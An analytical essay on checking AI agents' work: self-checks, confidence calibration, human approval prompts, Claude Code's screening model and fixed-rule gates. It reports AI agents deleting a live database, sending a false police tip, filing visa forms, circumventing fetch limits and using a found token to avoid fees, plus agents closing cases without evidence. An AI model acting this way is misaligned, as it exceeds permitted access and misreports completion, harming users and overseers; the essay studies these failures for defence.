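Salas ran the same plan and claims through a separate program that compared the evidence for each obligation with a written definition of "done". The program kept the case open. In a second version of the test, it also sent the agent a list of the missing evidence, allowed one more attempt, and closed the case after the evidence arrived. When the agent worked alone, it again closed the case without that evidence.

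These were three runs of one small model on a case that Salas wrote, so they can't show how often this happens. Reviewing a plan for missing obligations is easy to confuse with checking at the end that each obligation has been met. The agent did the first very well and skipped the second, so a good plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

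An agent can also estimate how likely it is to be right. These estimates can be badly *calibrated*, meaning that they are too high or too low on average, or they can fail to *discriminate*, meaning that right and wrong answers get similar estimates. Poor calibration is fairly easy to correct. If a model's estimate is always 98% and it is right 82% of the time, users can read 98% as 82%. But if every answer gets the same estimate, no correction can show which answers are wrong.

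On short questions, the best models do about as well as a careful person. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They scored the results with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% gets

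0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103 (lower is better), and a human tester scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, although it was one of the newer models. Developers therefore have to test the particular model they use.

The differences between models matter a lot when confidence decides which answers a person reviews. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models answer 41 questions about a large folder of financial documents, three times each. From the published results, one can work out what would happen if a person reviewed every answer with a stated confidence below 90%:

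| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with a stated confidence | 118 | 123 |
| Answers sent for review | 37 | 5 |
| Wrong answers sent for review | 14 | 4 |
| Wrong answers not reviewed | 9 | 22 |

Fable 5's confidence helps select answers for review, since reviewing less than a third of them finds 14 of the 23 errors. GPT-5.6 Sol expressed doubt about only five answers, four of which were wrong, and stated confidence of 90% or more in 22 other wrong answers. Much like the command-line agents' checks, its doubt usually indicated an error, but its confidence did not reliably indicate a correct answer.

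This was a small study, and its automatic grader marked some correct answers as wrong. Across all six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of at least 80%, but that share fell to about 50% under a provisional regrading. Regrading would also change the exact counts in the table.

Confidence is less useful on long tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of the same model then read each solution, without running it, and estimated the chance that it was correct:

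| | Average estimate | Actually correct | Success ranked above failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The last column measures discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 50%. The reviewers were far too optimistic and could hardly tell good solutions from bad ones. Their estimates were too high whether or not the reviewer's own model had written the code, so favouritism doesn't explain the optimism.

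The models' estimates of success were slightly more informative before the work began. When the models saw only the task, they ranked successes above failures 53% to 64% of the time. Seeing a plausible but wrong solution may raise a model's estimate, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Claude's confidence fell during 97% of its attempts, but by similar amounts in successes and failures, so the drop did not indicate whether an attempt would succeed either.

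When the researchers told the reviewers to look for bugs instead of asking whether the solution was correct, the share of failures with an estimate of 70% or more dropped from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, all estimates fell by about the same amount, which a simple correction could also have achieved. For the other two models, estimates fell more for failures than for successes, so looking for bugs may have helped them tell the two apart, but 100 tasks are too few to be certain.

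### What self-checks are good for

Self-checks still make agents much better. The command-line agents' average accuracy rose from 32% for the first complete solution to 57% for the final one. In the example of 100 solutions, the agents repaired 21 of the 42 errors they detected, which alone would bring the number of correct solutions to 53. The rest of the gain probably comes partly from agents that found no error in their first check but kept working and fixed one later. The share of detected errors that agents repaired ranged from 24% to 76%, and the agents that repaired the largest share also had the best final results.

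Training can improve how well models check their own work. Luo and colleagues had three smaller models each produce a first solution, had a stronger model check and repair those solutions, and then trained the smaller models on the repairs. The smaller models' final accuracy rose by 10 to 17 percentage points, and more than half of the average gain came after the first solution.

An agent also has information that an outside check would have trouble getting, especially if the reviewer sees only the finished work. The agent may have guessed at the meaning of an unclear instruction, skipped a file that was too large, or used an old document because it couldn't open the new one. By reporting such problems, it can trigger an outside check in situations that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee. For example, the rule "ask a person if the agent is unsure which customer the request refers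 to" doesn't require anyone to list every way a request can be unclear.

This works only if the agent notices the problem and reports it. In a separate test, Salas gave the model cases that lacked a type of policy document required for the decision. In 12 runs, it never proposed referring the case to someone else. A fixed rule that checked for that type of document stopped all 12 runs and let through all 120 runs with complete cases. But when Salas tried a rule of this kind on 30 cases prepared separately from the rule, it stopped all 23 incomplete cases but also all seven complete ones.

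Developers can get the benefit of self-checks without much of the risk if a report of a problem can add an outside check but a report of no problem can't remove one. The A340's fuel alarm lacked the protection against removing an outside check.

If a company using the command-line agents reviewed only the solutions in which the agent's first check reported an error, 26 of the 68 wrong solutions would get no outside review. If it instead let the agents finish their repairs and then reviewed every solution, 43 would still be wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors would miss about 9 of these, compared with about 14 if the agents had made no repairs. The real benefit of the repairs is probably smaller, because errors that survive an agent's own checks tend to be harder to catch, especially for a reviewer that reads the task the same way.

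## Approval gates for AI coding agents

A review of an agent's finished work comes too late if one of its commands has already destroyed something. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Leib (2026) describes the incident for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, but the volume held the live database, and deleting it also deleted its backups. According to the founder, Jeremy Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation.

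*An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that car rental businesses lost access to bookings and customer records in an outage of more than 30 hours. Railway kept disaster backups at another site and restored the data within 30 minutes of getting in touch with Crane.

The agent had instructions that should have prevented the deletion. Gizmodo quotes two that the agent apparently received, which were never to guess and never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asks. The deletion was a request to Railway, not a command to git, a program that tracks versions of code, so the second rule, read literally, didn't cover it. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had broken its rules and had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The model generated this explanation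 after the event, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

### Instructions and enforcement

An instruction works only if the agent follows it. A restricted credential works even if the agent doesn't, because the server refuses the request.

The agent at PocketOS had used a token, a kind of password for programs, that it found on the user's machine. Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF, says that the company created the token only to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could delete data. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to the whole account. Railway also offered tokens for a single project or environment. With a token limited to the staging environment, the request to delete the live database would have failed, whatever the agent had concluded. But these narrower tokens mainly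 limit where a program can act, not what it can do there, so a token for managing the live system's domains might still have been able to delete its data.

Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but deletions through its programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the interface too.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested written rules and an enforced gate on coding agents. The agents got small programming jobs that included a temptation, such as a forbidden route to a service or an access token they had no reason to use. Some also got a page of rules. The gate was a simple filter that blocked forbidden requests before they reached the service.

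Agents tried to cross a boundary in five of the 90 runs behind this gate, three without the rules and two with them. The gate blocked all 11 of their requests. In another 45 runs, the agents had no gate and only a neutral file without relevant rules. Forbidden requests reached the service in seven of these runs, although the service refused them in three of those seven. Because of an error in a script, Dhuri never ran the agents with the rules but without the gate at these boundaries, so the study can't show how well the rules work alone.

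The rules may have had some effect. All five attempts came from one agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Without the rules, the agent found and used a token in all five runs that offered one. In five runs with the rules, the token never reached the service, though the gate had to block one attempt.

But agents can read the same rules differently. The file required a unique key for any request that might arrive twice, and also required agents to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents gave priority to the task. A fourth, Codex CLI, added the key where the task hadn't asked for it, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Its reading was defensible, which is a good reason not to rely on written rules alone.

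### A person approves each action

In the traditional approval gate, a coding agent shows the developer a command and asks for permission to run it. The developer may know things that aren't in any file, such as that a database called "old" is still in use.

People nearly always approve a coding agent's commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a 93% approval rate in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates prove little by themselves, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. So Anthropic also tested how people respond to a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers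 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had little to lose in a test environment, so developers may be more careful with their own systems. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. But developers report similar habits. In a survey of 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in it.

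Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how heavily developers used agents, which could affect both what they knew and how closely they reviewed actions.

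*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed the command but not its effect on the files.

People seem to check more carefully when they have something concrete to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. In the survey, developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were also less likely to approve several types of risky action without close review.

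*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure instead of trust. For example, a tool might stop asking for permission after a hundred consecutive approvals, even though the developer read only the first twenty requests.

### A second model screens the actions

Claude Code's auto mode gives most approval decisions to a second language model. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode by November 2026, with a few exceptions.

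Reading files and editing files inside the project don't need the screening model's approval, since reading changes nothing and developers can review the edits later. The model screens riskier actions, such as system commands and requests to outside services. It sees the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier actions. Anthropic gives two reasons:

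- The agent could otherwise talk the screening model into a bad decision, for example by stating that the user had already approved the action.
- Web pages and files can contain hostile instructions, which would reach the screening model through the results.

Hiding the explanations removes an obvious way for the agent to report that all is well, the kind of report that silenced the A340's fuel alarm. But it also means that if a command cancels job 123, the screening model can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up. When Anthropic included the hidden text, the model did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users wanted. Given only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things users had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since given the model some facts about the project, such as whether code is about to go to a public or private destination.

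Screening has two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it objects, the model considers the action again and reasons step by step. Anthropic published these error rates:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

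With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up" a proposed change, for example, doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic tried to fix this by improving the instructions, but the drawbacks of each attempt outweighed its benefits.

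On the commands from the study with paid testers, auto mode did much better than the people, blocking 937 of the 1,053 (89%). According to the published counts, the testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so they would have added little as a second check. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have rejected about 16. The commands that the model missed were apparently harder for people too, much like the inputs on which separately written programs failed together.

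Other evidence for auto mode is weaker. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In an outside test with hostile instructions hidden in the material the agents read, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without a gate, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the test is good evidence that the agents themselves resist such attacks but shows little about how much the gate helps.

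The screening model has authority, runs separately from the agent and doesn't depend on the agent's explanations. It is least independent in its design. When Anthropic described the system, the screening model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so one Claude model was judging another, and the two might well misread a request in the same way.

### Fixed program logic

A gate can also be an ordinary program that applies fixed rules. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes a small one for a personal assistant. The program assumes that every tool can change data unless a label marks it as read-only, so a new tool without a label needs confirmation by default. It holds each change until Lambert confirms that exact operation. The model can't skip this step, but the check still depends on a person who may be tired of responding to requests.

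In VReAct, fixed rules check the work first, and a model judges only what passes. Afoud and Wu tested parts of this design on multi-step questions, using a small language model. The fixed rules rejected work 24 times, and 8 of those rejections led to a different answer that the system then accepted. The model judges rejected work 3 times, and one of those rejections had the same result. These counts can't be used to decide whether the rules or the model judges are better, because the model judges ran in only one of the five configurations and saw only work the rules had passed.

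The benefit of the rules themselves is also uncertain. Agents without them answered none of ten questions, while the best version with them answered eight and declined the other two. But that version also had controls that stopped the agent from repeating the same action, which may explain much of the difference. The pilot covered only five distinct questions and included no coding tasks.

In one case that Afoud and Wu describe, an agent submitted a placeholder instead of an answer, and all seven rules for answers let it through. A model judge caught it, and Afoud and Wu then added a rule for this mistake in three lines of code. The case suggests that a sensible way to combine models and rules is to use a model to discover new kinds of error and then write a fixed rule for each one that keeps coming back.

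### Twenty-four records with planted defects

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) directly compares models against fixed rules. In its system, AI agents change the settings of routers, the devices that direct network traffic, but can't declare a job finished. A program collects new readings from the routers. A gate with fixed rules then tests whether the readings meet the job's requirements, come from the right routers and are newer than the latest change. A language model also reviews the readings and can block completion, but it can't approve a job the gate has rejected.

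The gate worked well on the problems its rules covered. In 27 cases, the readings looked right but came from the wrong router, belonged to a substituted record or were out of date. The gate rejected all of these cases, whereas a check of their content alone accepted them all.

To find out what the language model added, Zhang and colleagues started with six sound records and made four altered versions of each. Each of the 24 altered records had one visible defect:

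- It contained an outdated snapshot.
- It attributed output to a command that wasn't among those required.
- One of its readings contradicted a later one.
- It presented a monitoring summary as raw output from a device.

GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark each judged all 30 records three times, in random order and without labels. Both models accepted every record every time, including the 24 defective ones. A fixed checker accepted the six sound records and rejected the 24 defective ones.

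The checker had a large advantage because the researchers wrote it for exactly these four kinds of defect, but it couldn't recognise any others. The system's regular gate also used fixed rules, and it passed all 24 defective records because its rules didn't cover these defects. Fixed rules are therefore reliable for problems that someone has already described, but they can miss other problems as badly as the two models did.

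The result still counts against model reviewers. Nobody had hidden the defects, and a developer who treated agreement between two models over three rounds as confirmation would have accepted every defective record. Stronger models might do better, and the experiment used only six tasks on small networks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benefit of their model reviewer remains unproven.

### The gatekeeper requirements

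A reference monitor has to be always invoked, tamperproof and small enough to analyse completely. The three gates compare as follows:

| | Person | Screening model | Fixed rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who judges? | The developer | A second language model | A program, by rules written in advance |
| What does the judge see? | Usually the command, not its effect | The user's messages, the proposed actions and some facts about the project | Only what the rules refer to |
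| Who can overrule it? | Nobody, at that moment | The user | Whoever controls the rules |
| Always invoked? | No, many users turn prompts off | Only for actions outside the exempt categories | Only for requests that pass through it |
| Tamperproof? | The agent can't alter the person, but can influence what the person believes | Partly, since it ignores the agent's explanations | Yes, if the agent can't change the rules or the program |
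| Small enough to analyse? | No | No | Often |

Of the three, only fixed rules can meet all the requirements, but they don't meet them automatically, and the location of the gate matters. Railway's 48-hour delay was a simple rule that may have worked perfectly on the website, but the agent's request never went through the website. Similarly, a gate inside a coding tool can check only the actions that go through that tool. The provider's server receives every request to delete a volume, whichever program sends it, so it is a much better place for a rule about deletions.

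The size requirement can also be harder to meet than it looks, because a short rule that is easy to analyse may depend on a long chain of software that isn't. Dhuri's gate only had to compare each request with a short list. Zhang and colleagues needed about 10,000 lines of new code for their system, which mostly collects readings that the gate can trust. Their guarantees also assume that the routers report accurate readings and that nobody has tampered with the program that collects them.

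Users cannot always overrule auto mode. The agent can ask the user to approve a blocked action, but Anthropic designed the screening model to block some actions even if the user approves them, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To take one of these actions, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### What fewer interruptions cost

Auto mode's error rates show the price of interrupting people less. Suppose 10,000 actions need a decision, and 10 of them are dangerous. Anthropic doesn't publish the real share of dangerous actions, so the 10 is an assumption. The fast filter alone would block 9,990 × 8.5% = 849 harmless actions, while both stages together would block 9,990 × 0.4% = 40. The other figures follow in the same way:

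| | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked | Prompts for a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No gate | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Person, at the testers' catch rate | 8.6 | Not published | 10,000 |
| Fast filter alone | 0.7 | 849 | Depends on blocks |
| Both stages | 1.7 | 40 | Depends on blocks |

The second stage lets through about one more dangerous action and avoids 809 needless blocks. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually finds another way. If that takes a minute, avoiding the needless blocks saves about 13 hours of the agent's time. That could justify the risk of losing one more scratch file, but not of another outage like the one at PocketOS.

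If 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous instead of 10, the second stage would let through about 10 more dangerous actions and avoid about 800 needless blocks, or 77 for each extra miss. A company whose agents often work on live systems might then reasonably prefer the stricter filter.

Needless blocks also bring back the prompts that auto mode is supposed to replace. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user. If every action were harmless, needless blocks would reach the limit of 20 after about 235 actions (20 / 0.085) with the fast filter alone, but only after about 5,000 with both stages. A long session with only the fast filter would therefore soon depend again on a person, who may by then be paying little attention.

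A careful developer would probably do better than the row for a person suggests. Someone who caught nine of the ten dangerous actions would do better than both stages of auto mode. But at ten seconds per prompt, 10,000 decisions take about 28 hours, and the testers' attention dropped long before that. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step back for people who examine every action, and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

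### Using the gates together

A company can use different gates for different actions. Fixed rules are best for the few actions that it can name in advance and never wants an agent to take, such as deleting the live database. If the agent's credential doesn't permit the deletion, the server rejects it regardless of what the user agreed to, which avoids the screening model's most common mistake of misjudging that agreement. The screening model can handle the many commands that nobody could list, as long as the company can tolerate the harm from those it wrongly allows.

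That leaves far fewer decisions for a person, who can then spend more time on each. I think a person should mainly review plans and irreversible changes, presented with their expected effects. Asking a person to approve everything the screening model has already allowed adds very little. In Anthropic's study, it would have reduced missed commands from 116 to 110.

Making actions reversible helps when every gate misses a mistake. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, more than half of the responses about what would justify greater autonomy were requests for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. Railway's delay on deletions now gives customers 48 hours to notice a mistake, whether a person, a model or a rule allowed the deletion. The delay would not help with a leaked password, which is one reason to keep a strict gate on any action that sends data out.

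## A false police tip: when no rule covers the action

Deleting a live database, as in the PocketOS case, is obviously dangerous. Agents can also do harm through actions that nobody thought to forbid. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a witness account of an unsolved killing and sent it to the Philadelphia police through a form on their website. The list of prohibitions in its instructions didn't mention forms.

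Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case and several others in which Claude models did things the company hadn't intended. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report at length. In this case, the model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

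Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, buying anything, entering personal data and submitting anything "destructive". The company says the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

The tip never reached an investigator. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police later found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic says it called the police on 8 October, but the police say the call came on 7 October. The police described the delay as unacceptable.

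The spam filter was the only check that worked, and nobody had designed it to catch invented evidence. The reason it flagged the tip isn't public. If it was the vague wording or the empty contact fields, the filter would probably also flag a tip from a real witness who is afraid to leave a name, and it might have let through a more detailed false tip. Anthropic says that the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact, which is true of this tip, but mostly because the filter happened to flag it.

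Anthropic currently thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If so, its mistake was about where the text was going. A sample witness statement that is harmless in a draft becomes a false report once it is in a police database.

The same report also describes a model that submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) describes 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents sent to the State Department after practice environments failed to load. Better instructions might have prevented the police tip, but they would have done less to prevent the visa applications, because the model went past the point where it was supposed to stop. That case needed a gate to block submission.

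### Why the list had a gap

A list of prohibitions permits everything it doesn't mention, so whoever writes one has to think of each harmful action in advance. That was especially hard here because the test sent the model to random pages, and nobody knew what those pages would let it do.

Four of the five prohibitions name an action, such as making a purchase. The fifth forbids submitting anything destructive, which describes an effect. A broad reading of "destructive" would cover the tip, which could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person. But in computing, the word usually means deleting or overwriting data, and the tip only added a record. The rule at PocketOS had a similar gap, because it covered destructive commands to one program and the agent sent its request to another.

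Anthropic could add "never submit a form" to the list. This would prevent another false tip, but a search box is also a form, so the model could no longer look up a book in a library catalogue. The rule also wouldn't prevent the other cases in the report. Some Claude models used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages for them. During a statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Each of these actions would need its own prohibition, which someone would have to think of in advance.

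Brinsa (2026), in *Safe, as They See It*, notes that Anthropic thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had spelled out what was in scope. Anthropic also concedes that in ordinary use, Claude gets ambiguous tasks every day with no defined scope.

### Four ways to close the gap

The safest list names what the agent may do and blocks the rest. Browsers normally use one type of request to fetch a page and another to send data, so a filter outside the model could let only the first type through. It would block most tip forms, payments and registrations without analyzing their content. But developers could then no longer test how the model handles forms, which are a large part of what people want web agents for. A few actions would also get past the filter, because some websites change their records in response to an ordinary page request, such as a click on an "unsubscribe"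 link. For now, Anthropic has gone further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

A prohibition can instead describe the harm, as in "Don't give false information to anyone outside the test". This covers police tips, product reviews and insurance claims, including forms its author has never heard of. But something has to decide whether a statement is false. That would have been easy with the tip, since a language model can't have seen anyone in a street. It is much harder with a sentence like "the package arrived damaged", which might be true if the agent is acting for a customer.

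Holding irreversible actions until a person approves them would also have stopped the tip, provided the person was paying attention. Suppose the test covers 10,000 pages and the model tries to submit something on one page in five. At 15 seconds each, the 2,000 decisions would take more than eight hours, and people who approve coding agents' commands become careless much sooner than that. Someone also has to decide which actions count as irreversible. Anthropic could have phoned the police the same evening to withdraw the tip, but the call would not have undone a visit if a detective had already gone to someone's home.

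The last option is to rely on the model's judgement. It is the only one of the four that needs no list, definition or reviewer, but it is a self-assessed check, and this model's judgement had just failed. Judgement is also hard to test in advance. The software developer Simon Willison quotes an example from the system card Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 4.5. In one set of extreme scenarios, Haiku often said it was probably in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations.

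The four options give different results for different actions:

| | Search a library catalogue | Send the false tip | Query a paid database with a token from a public page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permit only page requests | Usually allowed | Blocked | Allowed if it looks like an ordinary page request |
| Forbid false statements and unauthorised access | Allowed | Blocked if the check recognises the falsehood | Blocked if the check can tell that a fee applies |
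| Hold changes to outside records | Allowed | Held for a person | Allowed, because reading changes nothing |
| Rely on the model | Allowed | The model sent it | The model did it |

None of them reliably handles both harmful actions. A developer can combine them by changing what happens when no rule applies. Permitted actions go ahead, forbidden ones fail, and anything else goes to a reviewer. The tip would then have gone to a reviewer because the lists didn't mention forms. But the reviewer also gets a lot of harmless requests until the lists cover the common ones.

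### Rules and standards in law

Legislators can't foresee everything people will do either. They can write a *rule*, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, or a *standard*, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when someone works out what the law requires. The legislator does most of this before anyone acts if the law is a rule, while a court does it afterwards, for the particular case, if the law is a standard. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, applies the same distinction to checks on AI agents.

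In Kaplow's analysis, a rule takes more work to write and a standard takes more work to apply. Rules are therefore better for conduct that happens often and in much the same way, and standards are better for conduct that is rare or varied. Suppose it takes 40 hours to research and write a good rule for one kind of web form, the rule takes almost no time to apply, and judging a single case without it takes five minutes. The rule saves time overall after 40 × 60 / 5 = 480 cases. Agents meet payment forms far more often than that, so a rule about purchases is worth writing, but hardly any agent will ever come across a form for homicide tips.

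So it was reasonable for Anthropic's list not to mention tip forms. The mistake was that only the word "destructive" covered what the rules left out, and that word was not an adequate standard.

A standard makes drivers slow down partly because they expect a court to judge them later, and a court can order compensation. A later verdict on an agent comes too late to stop the tip, so a person or a system has to apply the standard to every case before the action takes effect. A language model can do this in seconds, which makes standards more attractive. If judging a case takes five seconds instead of five minutes, the rule in the example has to cover 28,800 cases to save the time spent writing it. But this assumes that the model's verdicts are as good as those of the person it replaces.

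Standards work well when there is time to study what happened. When NIST measures how often AI models cheat in tests, it counts solutions that violate the evaluator's intent as well as those that break the written rules. The evaluators can read the whole record before they decide, and nobody is waiting for permission to go ahead.

### Anthropic's argument for judgement

Anthropic explains its own choice between rules and judgement in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour it wants its models to have. Anthropic acknowledges that fixed rules let people know in advance what the model will do, make violations easy to spot, don't require anyone to trust the model's good sense, and make it harder to talk the model into something bad. But rules don't anticipate every situation, and following one rigidly can do harm where it no longer serves its purpose. Judgement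 can adapt to new situations, but it is less predictable and harder to evaluate.

Anthropic therefore generally prefers judgement, and considers firm rules most useful under three conditions:

- Mistakes are so costly that predictability becomes critical.
- The model's judgement may not be robust enough.
- Without a firm commitment, people would have an incentive to manipulate the model.

Anthropic also argues that training a model to follow a narrow rule even when doing so helps nobody may teach it a broader lesson. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. A model trained to do this even when it isn't in the person's interest might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping.

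The constitution still contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. The model isn't supposed to weigh these against anything else. They can't conflict with each other, because each restricts only the model's own actions, and it can always comply with all of them by refusing. The rule on Flight 903 had no harmless fallback like this, because blanking the screens was itself dangerous.

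By these criteria, there is a fairly good case for a firm rule against sending invented statements to the police. A single false tip does limited damage, but many copies of a model could swamp a tip line. This model's judgement was not robust, and someone could use the excuse "it's only an example" to get an agent to file a false report. The constitution's honesty requirements apply to sincere statements but not to performances such as role-play, so the model needs good judgement even to tell which it is producing. But the tip isn't a fair test of the constitution, because Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, before it published the document.

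The argument is about how to guide a model from the inside. The model applies both its learned rules and the values it weighs to itself, so neither provides an independent check. Anthropic partly accepts this, and tells Claude in the constitution that it isn't the only safeguard because Anthropic and the companies that use the model have their own. In Philadelphia, the only outside safeguard that acted before the tip reached an investigator belonged to the police website.

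### Can models tell which conditions a fixed test can settle?

A company that uses both rules and standards has to sort its requirements into those that simple code can check, such as whether it keeps its logs for 24 months, and those that code can't settle, such as whether a disclosure is "adequate". An agent in banking may have to obey thousands of regulatory requirements, so the company may be tempted to let a language model sort them.

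Rhodes tested how well models do this with 832 conditions. Of these, 231 came from the EU AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which oversees US brokers, and 73 came from the rules of a credit agent already in use. Another 328 were artificial, and 200 were deliberately clear cases. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B each labelled every condition as one that a fixed test can settle or one that needs judgement.

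The models agreed almost perfectly on the clear cases. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, each pair scored between 0.92 and 0.99. On the legal text, the scores fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. The more dangerous mistake is to label a condition as testable when it needs judgement, and the rate of this mistake depended heavily on the type of text:

| Conditions needing judgement that the model called testable | Legal text (78 conditions) | The agent's rules (24 conditions) |
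| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 46% |

A company that chose GPT-4o for its caution on legal text would have picked the worst of the four models for its agent's rules. Rhodes thinks the models misjudged these rules because the rules look mechanical. One rule forbids the agent to set the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. Checking this looks like a simple lookup, but the agent fills in the field itself, so a program that read it would only be repeating the agent's claim that the customer agreed.

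Requiring all four models to agree worked well on legal text, where the models had different biases. They unanimously called 33 conditions testable, and 32 of those labels were right. On the agent's rules, they unanimously called 41 conditions testable, but only 34 (83%) of those labels were right. Claude Opus made the dangerous mistake of wrongly calling a condition testable only seven times on the agent's rules, and all seven were in the unanimous set, so the other three models made every one of those mistakes too. If the models had erred independently, all four would have made the same mistake on only one or two conditions.

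### Why nobody reviews the dangerous mistake

Many systems send hard cases to a better judge or a person, but only if the condition was first labelled as needing judgement. Suppose a firm has to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare the two dates. But if the model also labels "material" as testable by code, the code might look for the word "conflict" and pass every disclosure that contains it, with no sign of doubt to trigger a review. The opposite mistake, sending the dates to a judge, only adds an unnecessary model call.

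Anthropic's prohibition on destructive submissions could fail in the same way. If a model turned it into a test of whether a request deletes or overwrites data, the false tip would pass that test, and the system would record that the agent had complied.

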